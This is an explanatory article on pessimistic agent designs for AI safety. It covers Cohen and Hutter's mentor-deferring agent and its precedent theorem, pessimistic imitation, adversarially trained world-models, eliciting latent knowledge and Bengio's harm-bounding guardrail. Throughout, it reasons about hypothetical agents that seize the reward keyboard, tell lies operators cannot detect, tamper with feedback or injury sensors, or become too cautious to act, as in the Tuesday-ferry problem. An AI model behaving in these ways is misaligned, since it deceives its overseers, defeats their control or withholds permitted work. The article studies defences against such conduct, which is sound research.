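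Avoiding disaster doesn't guarantee high reward in general, since a car that never moves is safe but gets no one anywhere. The result holds because the agent avoids disaster by learning to act like a mentor who also earns reward.

#### What the agent has to assume

The most important assumption is that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If s and s′ are two states and m(s) is the mentor's action in s, then

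TV[P(s, m(s)), P(s, m(s′))] ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

Here P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and TV is the total variation distance. The assumption means that using the advice for s′ in a nearby state s has almost the same consequences as using the right advice for s. It plays the same role as the smoothness assumption in SafeOpt. With L = 1, using advice from a state 0.01 away changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most 0.01.

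This holds only if the description of the state is detailed enough. A wet road and an icy road may look nearly identical to a camera but require very different braking. If the agent's description treats the two as close, the agent may brake on ice as it learned to on wet roads, without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may fail when states represent only physical positions, but argue that a sufficiently rich description should satisfy it.

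The mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn from examples. One version of the result also requires that the next state not be too concentrated on any particular outcome, so that rare, contrived situations can't repeatedly cause the agent to make mistakes. The other version drops this condition but restricts the mentor's possible policies more tightly.

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, because regret is measured against the mentor, and an agent that follows its mentor off a cliff has none. The guarantee also describes what happens as T grows, so it doesn't establish how many questions a particular surgical robot or car would need to ask before its supervisor could stop watching.

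## Can a pessimistic agent avoid disasters nobody has specified?

An agent that stops asking for help has to stay safe for as long as it runs. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that if the chance of an irreversible error never drops below some fixed level above zero, an agent that runs without resets will eventually make one. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding such an error for 10,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for 100,000.

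Cohen and Hutter prove a guarantee for their pessimistic agent that holds for as long as the agent runs. The guarantee covers even disasters that the designers never described, as long as the mentor would not cause them. The agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run in a realistic world, but Cohen has since proposed a version that developers could try to train.

### When the agent defers to its mentor

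In a simple world, a weak agent could stay safe by repeating only actions it has seen its mentor take in the same state. This fails if states rarely recur, or if the world changes so that a previously safe action becomes dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's history-based theories allow for both. The agent may start with infinitely many theories, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true one is among them.

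Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ so that values also stay in that range. The true rewards never fall below some small positive number, but the agent doesn't know this, so it can still consider plausible a theory that predicts a reward of exactly 0.

At each step, the agent redraws its β-set and finds the maximin policy. It also keeps a posterior over models of its mentor, which it updates only on steps when the mentor acts. It then decides who will choose the next action:

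1. It samples one theory and one mentor model according to their posterior probabilities. It calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor model if that theory is true.
2. It calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own maximin policy.
3. It draws a positive random number Z, for example from the range between 0 and 2.
4. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its maximin policy.

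Suppose X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5. The agent defers if Z is below 0.3, which has a probability of 15% if Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. If X is no higher than Y, the agent acts on its own.

Because the agent samples theories instead of averaging them, even an unlikely theory can lead it to defer to the mentor. If a theory with a probability of 1% implies that the mentor would do much better, the agent samples it about once in a hundred steps and may then defer. The agent also defers when Y is 0, which happens when every policy open to it is worthless under at least one plausible theory. The safety proof depends on this second reason for deferring.

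### Why the agent leaves unprecedented events alone

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when the agent's history, including its latest action, belongs to the set. One example is pressing a certain red button for the first time. Another is taking an action after which "everyone is probably about to be dead," as Cohen put it in a 2020 forum post about the agent.

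Let μ be the true theory and E an event that has never happened. The proof depends on a second theory, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Cohen and Hutter ensure the agent considers μ_E by giving it every theory that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E only has to run the program for μ and check at each step whether E has happened. If that check fits within the limits, μ_E is among the agent's theories and has a positive prior probability. This probability can be written as c_E · w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior probability of μ.

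Data can't change this ratio before E happens, because both theories give every observation the same probability until then. Even a million steps without E are no evidence against E being a disaster. For example, if w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, then μ_E starts with a probability of 0.00001. If the data raise the probability of μ to 0.5, that of μ_E rises to 0.0005.

The probability of μ_E could still become tiny if misleading data made the truth look unlikely, but this rarely happens to a Bayesian agent. If μ is true, the expected value of 1/w(μ) after the next observation equals its current value, so it behaves like a share price that is not expected to rise or fall. Such a price has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c times its starting level, because otherwise an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that level. So the chance that w(μ) ever falls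 to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, whatever the agent does.

Suppose that the current probability of μ_E is greater than 1 − β. Then μ_E must be in the β-set, because the theories in that set have a total posterior probability of more than β, and adding μ_E's probability from outside the set would bring the sum above 1. Any policy whose next action causes E therefore has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the maximin policy avoids E. If none does, then Y is 0 and the mentor chooses the action. The agent does not cause E in either case.

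The agent can therefore cause E only if the probability of μ_E has fallen to 1 − β or lower. For this to happen, w(μ) must have fallen from its starting value to (1 − β)/c_E. Applying the limit on such falls gives the theorem:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true theory. Cohen and Hutter call this the "Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem". In the summary of Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing any given new event that its mentor would never cause.

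If a program can check within the limits whether the mentor would ever take a given action, then as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take. The agent also has no reason to use an unprecedented event as a means to another goal, because no plan has a positive pessimistic value at the moment it causes the event.

#### How close to 1 β has to be

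With w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, the product in the bound is 0.00001. To be 99% sure that the agent never causes E, a designer needs 1 − β to be a hundredth of this product, so β must be 0.9999999. A seemingly cautious β of 0.95 makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. The table gives the β needed for 99% safety in other cases.

| Prior probability of the truth, w(μ) | Relative probability of μ_E, c_E | β needed |
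|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.9999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999995 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.9999999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.999999995 |

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take all the early actions and then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could make w(μ) quite large. The benefit is limited because w(μ) can't exceed 1 and mentor-led data that don't include E leave c_E unchanged.

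c_E depends on how complicated the event is. A common prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it, so c_E is about 0.001 if checking for E adds 10 bits and about 10⁻³⁰ if it adds 100. In the 100-bit case, 1 − β has to be about 10⁻³⁴ when w(μ) is 0.01. Designers don't have to describe the disaster, but they need to know roughly how long a description would be. A realistic description of human extinction might take far more than 100 bits.

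The check is harder when the harm is delayed. If an action leads to a disaster only years later, the event to avoid is "taking an action that will probably lead to this disaster". According to Cohen's post, the theorem covers such events too, but recognizing one may take much more computation than recognizing the disaster itself, and perhaps more than the agent's theories can use.

The risks from different events don't accumulate, however, because the guarantee for every event depends on the same condition, that the true theory's probability doesn't fall too far. In the table's first row, there is a 99% chance that the agent respects precedent for all events with a c_E of at least 0.001 at once. Unfortunately, this includes harmless events. The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so an agent that is certain not to be the first to press the red button is equally certain not to be the first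 to try an equally simple improvement.

### The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor

An agent that always deferred to its mentor would be safe but useless. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, their agent's probability of deferring goes to zero and the value of its maximin policy eventually falls no more than an arbitrarily small amount below the value of the mentor's policy.

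Every theory that stays in the plausible set eventually makes almost the same predictions as the truth about the results of the agent's actions. The theories' predictions can still differ for actions the agent never takes, which is why μ_E can stay in the set forever. If acting like the mentor would earn clearly more than the maximin policy, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability. It would then keep seeing the results of the mentor's actions, until even the worst plausible theory assigned them the correct value. But the agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so that policy could no longer be worse than the mentor's. The mentor's advantage must therefore disappear, which removes the agent's main reason to defer.

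A zero value of Y makes the agent defer only finitely many times. Suppose that E is the arrival of step 1,000, which no action can prevent. Under μ_E, every policy has zero value at that step, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent lets the mentor act. The mentor's action brings a positive reward, which rules out μ_E, and the agent resumes acting. This is why true rewards must never be 0. Cohen says that if operators broke this rule, the performance results would fail but the safety theorem would still hold.

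These results describe the limit and give no estimate of how long the agent needs its mentor. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in such general worlds, and traps make regret bounds impossible there. The total number of questions may be infinite. For example, if the agent deferred with probability 1/t at step t, that probability would go to zero, but the expected number of questions would grow without bound, reaching about 14 after a million steps.

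*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also objects to how such results measure success. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent and the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that has entered Hell therefore counts as doing well, since the mentor could do no better from there. The safety theorem partly answers this objection, because the agent probably won't enter Hell if β is high enough, but the reward guarantee is then only as strong as the safety guarantee.

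In another result from the same group, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general any algorithm that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor can always avoid one. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's bound because that bound depends on the prior. For any fixed β, there can be worlds in which c_E · w(μ) is so small that the bound guarantees nothing. Plaut and colleagues point out that the Bayesian approach needs a prior that includes the truth or something close to it and a posterior that someone can compute, and that both requirements are difficult to meet.

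The computation is infeasible even for tiny worlds. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for an approximately optimal action considers every possible history up to a planning horizon. In a world with two actions, two observations and two rewards, if γ is 0.9 and the designer accepts an error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps, which gives 8⁴⁴ histories, or about 5 × 10³⁹. The algorithm also picks the worst theory separately at each step instead of finding the worst one for the whole policy, so it is more cautious than the agent it approximates. This is the same excess caution as assuming a headwind in both directions in the delivery robot example. It can make useful plans look worse, but it doesn't weaken the safety argument, because an action that causes E still has a value of 0.

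### A pessimist can outperform its mentor

An ordinary imitator could also learn to match the mentor and ask fewer questions over time. Cohen and Hutter use a simple example to show that their agent can outperform the mentor. At each step, the agent or the mentor chooses heads, which earns 1, or tails, which earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, earning 0.75 on average. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, with probability 1, however close β is to 1.

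The proven improvement is small. For γ = 0.9, their argument guarantees heads in only about 51% of choices, although an agent that always chose heads would earn a third more than the mentor. The case for a larger advantage in realistic tasks is informal. Cohen and Hutter tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real. An agent with β = 0.99 should exploit such patterns, but the safety calculation above needed a β of 0.9999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain. Cohen admits in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may never become much better than a human.

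The coin example also shows a gap in what the safety theorem covers. Suppose an observer keeps testing whether the choices have a slight bias toward heads. With a fair coin, the observer would probably never become 99% sure of a bias. With the pessimistic agent, the observer becomes that sure with probability 1 if the bias being tested is small enough. But at a very high β, the agent is unlikely to make the choice that first convinces the observer. The mentor must usually make it, with an ordinary toss, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the tally close to the threshold. In the same way, a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might cause one in a situation that the agent has created, and the theorem does not rule this out.

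#### Imitating pessimistically

A pessimistic imitator narrows this gap by staying closer to the person it learns from. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the minimum to models of a human demonstrator instead of theories of the world. They choose the plausible models with the α rule, which Bengio and colleagues later used for theories. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest that any plausible model gives it, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help 20% of the time.

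Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also limited with the imitator in charge. They tested the method in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs, it asked for help with an average of about 487 of roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit. This is evidence that fading supervision can work when a computer can check every model, though the imitator cannot aim for more reward than the travel agent earns.

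Averaging over the models instead of taking the minimum can be dangerous if a reward-seeking agent uses the result as its reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximizes reward while keeping its Kullback–Leibler divergence from an averaging imitator below a limit. Suppose something happens for the first time, and models with 1% of the posterior predict that the human would now seize control of the reward. If the agent does so, its total divergence from then on is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. The divergence stops growing because each further step of the takeover fits those models and raises their probability.

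More data on ordinary human behavior barely helps, because it doesn't cover what the human would do after an event that has never happened. A pessimistic imitator would help, because it gives the takeover zero probability if any plausible model does, which makes the divergence infinite. The 2024 paper calls this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do", but didn't test it because there was no practical version.

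### Training an agent inside an adversary's world

Cohen's 2020 post also suggested approximating the search for the worst theory with an adversary, which would look for a simple theory that fits past observations well but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later proposal by Cohen, develops this into a training method. The agent acts in the real world and collects data. The adversary then trains a world-model to give the agent as little reward as possible while still predicting these data almost as well as the best model. The agent trains inside this world-model, and the cycle repeats.

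For a policy π, the adversary looks for

min over ν of V(π, ν), among theories with loss(ν) ≤ loss(ν̂) + c

where ν̂ is the best model and c is the adversary's leeway. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the data and can include a charge for complexity. A larger c makes the agent more pessimistic. RAMBO trains a world-model against its agent in much the same way, but its designers wanted higher scores on robot tasks. Cohen wants to prevent deception and loss of control.

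The leeway c plays the role of β. If a theory's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the product of its prior probability and the probability it gives the data, then c = 16 lets the adversary use any theory at least about a ten-millionth as probable as the best one.

#### Seizing the reward

An example from Cohen and Hutter shows why we might expect this to work. Suppose an agent's operators sit at a computer in Oxford and type in its rewards. One theory is that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. Another is that it depends on which keys someone presses. Both fit the data perfectly as long as the operators control the keyboard. The values and probabilities below are invented.

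| Plan | Keys determine reward (0.9) | Satisfaction determines reward (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Seize the keyboard | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

An agent that averages over the theories seizes the keyboard, as does one that trusts the most likely theory, but the pessimistic agent does its job. Cohen expects this protection to need a much lower β than the theorem does, because the theory about satisfaction is natural and has a substantial probability. However, he and Hutter stress that the arguments for both the danger and the remedy are informal here, and that the argument for the danger deserves to be taken more seriously.

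#### Lying and tampering with feedback

Cohen's argument about lying has the same form. Developers give the agent data in which every lie earned the lowest possible return. One theory that fits the data is that every lie earns this return, and another is that only recognized lies do. The second may well be more probable, and it is true if operators can punish only what they notice. But the adversary picks the first because it gives a deceptive agent less reward. In the adversary's world, the agent can try lies too subtle for any human to notice, and it finds that these also earn the lowest return.

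This is meant to solve the common problem of neural networks behaving unpredictably in situations unlike their training data. Developers can't include lies in that data that they would fail to recognize, but an agent can still experience such lies by practicing in the adversary's world.

A similar argument applies to tampering with feedback. If the data include only failed attempts, all of them punished, they fit both the theory that only failed attempts are punished and the theory that every attempt is. The adversary can choose the second theory, and the agent then learns not to tamper, even if a successful attempt would in fact be rewarded.

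Both arguments need very clean data. Suppose the data include 1,000 lies, and operators unknowingly rewarded three of them. A theory that gives each lie a 0.1% chance of escaping punishment has a loss about 22 higher than one that correctly predicts which lies people notice. With a leeway of 16, the adversary can no longer use the first theory. Cohen says it is easy enough to provide data in which lying has always had the worst outcome, but this is surely harder for a capable agent whose best lies go unnoticed. A dataset of deliberately written lies would help, as long as the rest of the data contain no successful lies.

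The theory that punishes all lies must also be simple enough. A leeway of 16 allows about 23 extra bits of description. That may be enough, because "a lie that people notice" seems to take more words to describe than "a lie". But a world-model might learn to predict punishment from whether people would disbelieve a statement, without representing whether the statement is true. Adding the concept of truth could then take far more than 23 bits.

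#### Reporting a hidden theft

This is the central difficulty in the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A plan could involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen. The model's internal calculations might reflect the tampering, but people see only the predicted images. Developers want to train a reporter, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about what is really happening.

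In their example, a reporter must report whether a diamond is still in its vault. People label videos by whether they can see the diamond, and the reporter learns to match the labels. A "direct translator" would report what the model's internal state implies about the diamond, while a "human simulator" would report what a person watching the video would believe. Both match the labels as long as people judge correctly, but if a thief takes the diamond and makes the cameras show it still in place, the human simulator will report that it is there.

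Cohen proposes keeping several reporters that fit the labels and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works as long as one of them is a direct translator, even if nobody knows which one. Another version trains a single reporter with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is present. This reporter must still match the labels, but if plausible reporters disagree, it learns to report that the diamond is gone.

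Training the same reporter many times might produce only human simulators, just as every reward model in the earlier ensembles gave lists higher scores. Searching directly for a reporter that announces a theft doesn't depend on repeated training happening to produce one, but it may find a reporter that announces a theft whenever a scene looks unfamiliar. That reporter would catch the thief but also raise the alarm when someone repaints the vault. In response, Cohen suggests combining pessimism with other proposed solutions. Many of these force bad reporters to be more complicated without ruling them out, which would let developers use less pessimism and get fewer false alarms.

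### Harmless novelty, bad mentors and weak adversaries

Pessimism can cause false alarms about anything the agent does. Cohen's example is a theory that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, which fits the experience of anyone who has never done so. If the adversary can find such a theory for every action, the agent can't act. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to the original agent in a comment on Cohen's post. If β is high enough for safety, the agent may always defer, and people won't give up more dangerous methods for one that makes agents useless.

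Cohen has several replies. If a mentor takes the ferry on a Tuesday, the theory no longer fits the evidence. Since the idealized agent eventually matches its mentor, pessimism can't block useful behavior forever. A penalty for complexity can also keep the adversary from choosing eccentric theories, and developers could make the agent pessimistic about only a few questions, such as whether it is lying. Finally, if the agent is too cautious to be useful, that failure is at least harmless.

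The appeal to the mentor is convincing for tasks that people already do, but weaker for the new discoveries that would make an advanced agent most valuable, because the mentor can't demonstrate what nobody knows how to do. The complexity penalty helps only if the theories that guard against disaster are simpler than the eccentric ones. A theory about Tuesday ferries may need fewer bits than a theory under which every undetectable lie is punished. If so, any leeway large enough to stop the agent from lying also stops it from taking the ferry.

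More pessimism can't fix an untrustworthy mentor. The theorem doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes, and once the mentor has caused an event without losing the reward, μ_E is false and the agent may cause the event again. A careless mentor can thus teach the agent that a dangerous action is acceptable by taking it once without losing the reward. The theorem can still cover a narrower event, such as taking that action while people are nearby, but this event has a smaller c_E and so needs a higher β.

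Cohen and Hutter require less of a human mentor than supervision methods require of a human who watches the agent and steps in. A supervisor may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but a mentor only has to avoid carrying it out. The more complicated the sequence is, the less likely anyone is to carry it out by accident.

The adversary in Cohen's practical proposal may also be too weak. The theorem assumes an exact minimum over all plausible theories, while a neural network only searches for a bad one. Cohen argues that training pushes the adversary directly toward lower rewards. But the agent trains to find high rewards in the same simulated world, so it will tend to discover whatever the adversary has overlooked. If one kind of subtle lie still earns high rewards in that world, the agent has an incentive to learn it, which brings back the optimizer's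 curse.

The leeway is also hard to control. Over a million predictions, a total leeway of 16 is 0.000016 per prediction, and two training runs of the same network usually differ by more than that. If developers instead allow 0.001 per prediction, the total is 1,000, which lets the adversary use astronomically improbable theories, and the agent would then avoid far more than ferries.

RAMBO's benchmark gains suggest that training against an adversary can work in practice, but the experiments measured only reward. Testing Cohen's safety arguments would require an agent that could benefit from telling its operators lies they can't detect, and experimenters who could detect those lies.

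## Can pessimism be confined to the question of harm?

An agent that is pessimistic about its whole reward may avoid harmless novelties, such as ferries on Tuesdays, as carefully as it avoids disasters. A narrower kind of pessimism might cost less. The agent seeks reward according to its average beliefs, but a separate check rejects any action that is too likely to do harm under some plausible theory. In symbols, the agent looks for

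max over a of Σ w(ν) · V(a, ν), among actions with max over ν in M of h(a, ν) ≤ c

where h(a, ν) is the probability that action a does harm if theory ν is true, and c is the highest risk the designer will accept.

The table adds invented probabilities of harm to the three-theory example.

| Action | Average value | Harm under Theory 1 (0.5) | Harm under Theory 2 (0.3) | Harm under Theory 3 (0.2) |
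|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a limit of 0.05, the check rejects B because of Theory 3. The agent then takes A, which has the higher average reward of the two remaining actions, while a maximin agent would take C. A is worth nothing if Theory 3 is true, but this doesn't affect the check because a low reward isn't harm. A check based on the average probability of harm, which is about 0.041 for B, would have allowed B.

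### A committee with one right member

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee. Each member has a different theory, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may overrule the member who is right. If it instead adopts the highest estimate of the danger from any member, it can't underestimate the danger, because that estimate is at least as high as the right member's. Theories usually differ in plausibility, so the committee also needs a rule for choosing its members, and their α-set is one such rule.

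The proposal began with Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). Bengio argued that ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit equally well, which can make a system confidently wrong about something deadly. He suggested training a network to represent the whole range of plausible explanations. Before each action, the system would search for a plausible explanation that predicts the action will cause major harm, and it would act only if it found none.

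Bengio and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea in a paper published in 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They treat harm as a yes-or-no variable, and each theory assigns a probability of harm to each action in each situation. The check runs while the agent is operating, since nobody can test every situation beforehand. It can be attached to any agent, whatever the agent's goal.

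### When the data are independent

The simpler theorem assumes that all observations come independently from one fixed distribution. For a proposed action, the check finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Call this cautious theory ν̃ and the true theory ν\*. The theorem says that, after enough data,

h(a, ν\*) ≤ h(a, ν̃)

The proof takes two steps. With enough independent data, the true theory becomes the most probable one and stays there, provided it had a positive prior and no two theories make identical predictions. From then on,

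w(ν\*) · h(a, ν̃) ≥ w(ν̃) · h(a, ν̃) ≥ w(ν\*) · h(a, ν\*)

The first inequality holds because no theory is more probable than the true one, and the second because ν̃ has the highest product. Dividing by w(ν\*) gives the result.

However, nobody knows when there is enough data. Suppose the true theory still has a posterior of 0.1 and gives an action a 50% chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.9 and gives it a 10% chance. Multiplying each posterior by the chance of harm gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.09 for the false one, so the check relies on the false theory and estimates the risk at 10% instead of 50%.

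Independence is also unrealistic for an agent that learns, because its choices change what it observes next.

### When the agent influences its data

For dependent data, the true theory may never become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues instead rely on the limit behind Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, that its posterior rarely falls far below its prior. For any tolerated chance of failure δ,

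P(w(ν\*) never falls below δ times its prior) ≥ 1 − δ

The reason is that 1/w(ν\*) doesn't rise on average. Suppose a coin is fair, but under a rival theory it lands heads 90% of the time, and the true theory and the rival each have a probability of 0.5. Heads would lower the true theory's probability to about 0.36, and tails would raise it to about 0.83. So 1/w(ν\*) goes from 2 to either 2.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, and the average is still 2.

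The general calculation is just as short. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to an observation z, and m(z) the average probability over all the theories, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies w(ν\*) by p(z)/m(z), so the expected value of 1/w(ν\*) after the observation is

Σ p(z) · m(z) / [w(ν\*) · p(z)] = Σ m(z) / w(ν\*) ≤ 1/w(ν\*)

because the probabilities m(z) add up to at most 1 over the observations that the true theory allows. A process with this property is a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality, a 1939 result about such processes, then gives the limit stated above.

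If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory therefore stays in the α-set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

h(a, ν\*) ≤ max over ν in the α-set of h(a, ν)

for every action at every step. The chance of failure covers the whole run, so it doesn't grow with the number of decisions.

A second version of the bound avoids the α-set. It takes the highest product of posterior and harm probability across theories, then divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. This version is easier to approximate but often useless, because it can exceed 1, the maximum for any probability. For example, if the true theory's prior is 0.001 and δ = 0.05, a theory with a posterior of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.001 makes the bound at least 10.

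The limit on how far the posterior falls can't be tightened much in general. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a probability of 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterward. If the true theory starts with a small prior, then 5% of the time its probability drops to about a twentieth of that prior and stays there.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the checks on a bandit with 10 arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and the agent can see which ones. A hidden list determines which features add 1 to an arm's average reward, and every reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has one theory for each of the 1,024 possible lists, and all start out equally probable. It chooses arms at random but favors those with a higher expected reward, averaged across its theories according to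 their probabilities.

The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds the average reward that the best arm would typically have. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict such as the one between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends early if the check rejects every arm.

The experimenters compared four checks over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the chance of an explosion. One check had access to the true theory, which would not be available in practice.

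| Check based on | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true theory | Almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| The average over theories | None at low limits, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| The α-set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| The α-set, middling α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
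| The α-set, α near 1 | Many | Higher up to a point, but explosions start to reduce it at a limit of 0.1 |
| The bound for independent data | Few, as with a low α | Low, as with a low α |

Even the check that uses the true probabilities fails at a limit of 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the total risk to 1%, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.0004.

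The bandit also shows how much caution the theorem can require. The theorem guarantees nothing here unless α is below 1/1,024, the prior probability of the true theory. Every theory starts with that probability, so any α this low puts all 1,024 in the set at the first step. Under one of them, every feature adds to the reward, and any arm with at least three features then has more than a 10% chance of exploding. The average arm has five features. With a limit of 0.1, the check would reject all ten arms in about 57% of episodes before the agent had done anything.

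At intermediate values of α, the α-set check sometimes did better than the plain average and sometimes worse, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer worst-case checking in practice. But the test was easy for averaging, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. Worst-case checking should help more when the prior is misleading, which this experiment didn't test.

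In another test, the agent chose arms at random and nothing stopped an episode early. With a large α, the check avoided underestimating the danger much more often than the theorem guarantees. But among arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the danger. Its good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so how often a check avoids underestimating danger across all actions is a poor measure of safety.

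### Deciding what counts as harm

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no definition of harm, because it avoids anything that might end its reward. An agent that is pessimistic only about harm does need one. In the keyboard example, seizing the operators' keyboard has the higher average value, so this second agent will seize it unless some plausible theory counts that as harm.

Bengio and colleagues need a source of data that carries information about harm, though they don't ask developers to write a formal rule. They leave the construction of that source to future work. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a mathematical definition of harm is essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. His alternative is to describe harm in ordinary language and have the system consider every plausible interpretation. This keeps the system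 from relying on a single convenient misreading. But under a worst-case check, any one of the remaining interpretations is enough to block an action, so if one of them counts hurt feelings as harm, the agent may be unable to criticize a bad essay.

The ferry problem can also return when pessimism is limited to harm, because a theory that Tuesday ferries bring disaster is a theory about harm. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since simple but mistaken theories can remain consistent with even a very large dataset. They suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behavior.

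In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests a still narrower approach. Developers would choose a question for which they have good examples, such as whether the agent is lying, and make the agent pessimistic only about that question. Suppose several ways of detecting lies fit the examples equally well. If one gives a statement a 30% chance of being a lie and the others give it 1%, the agent assumes 30%. It still uses its average beliefs about ferries, because theories about ferries have no bearing on whether a statement is a lie.

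This should greatly reduce the number of theories that can block an action, but the agent is then cautious only about the dangers its developers listed. An agent that never lies could still cause an accident, although its operators could at least ask it about the risks beforehand and expect an honest answer.

#### Tampering with the record

An agent may also learn about harm from records that it can influence. It could take harm to mean either that someone was hurt or that a sensor recorded an injury. As long as the sensor works, these two theories fit the data equally well, however much data the agent collects. An agent that trusts whichever theory it considers more likely may therefore conclude that disabling the sensor prevents harm.

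With a low enough α, both theories stay in the set. If tampering with the sensor counts as harmful under the theory about real injuries, the check can reject the first attempt, but it may not reject later ones. Suppose someone is hurt and the sensor misses it. If the theory about real injuries gave "no injury recorded" a probability of 0.001 and the rival gave it 0.999, this one observation makes the first theory about 1,000 times less probable relative to its rival. The first theory could then drop out of the set, which would make further tampering look safe.

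### Finding the cautious theory before the agent finds a gap

For the bandit, a computer can check all 1,024 theories. A realistic system would have to approximate the posterior, then search for a cautious theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to do both quickly. They also want bounds that need only partial explanations, like those people use when they imagine what could go wrong, because a complete theory of the world is too large to handle.

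Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such a system could become safer as computing power grows. More computation brings the estimates closer to the true posterior, even without more data. This is attractive because people usually expect more computing power to make AI more dangerous. However, it doesn't make the check less cautious, since even the exact α-set can contain too many alarming theories.

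The most serious errors come from theories that the network omits. Bengio (2024) points out that a missing theory can make the agent confidently wrong, whereas a false theory in the set only makes it too cautious. Sampling more theories from the same network is unlikely to reveal the gap, because the network rarely generates theories to which it wrongly assigns a very low probability. Bengio suggests having the network consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only dangers that people have also missed. This could still leave out many dangers, because the system may do things no person has done.

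An agent can also search for actions that the check wrongly allows. If the check misses one dangerous action in 10,000 and the agent considers 100,000 dangerous actions, the check will allow about ten, and an agent that benefits from those will tend to choose one. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the errors now in the estimate of harm.

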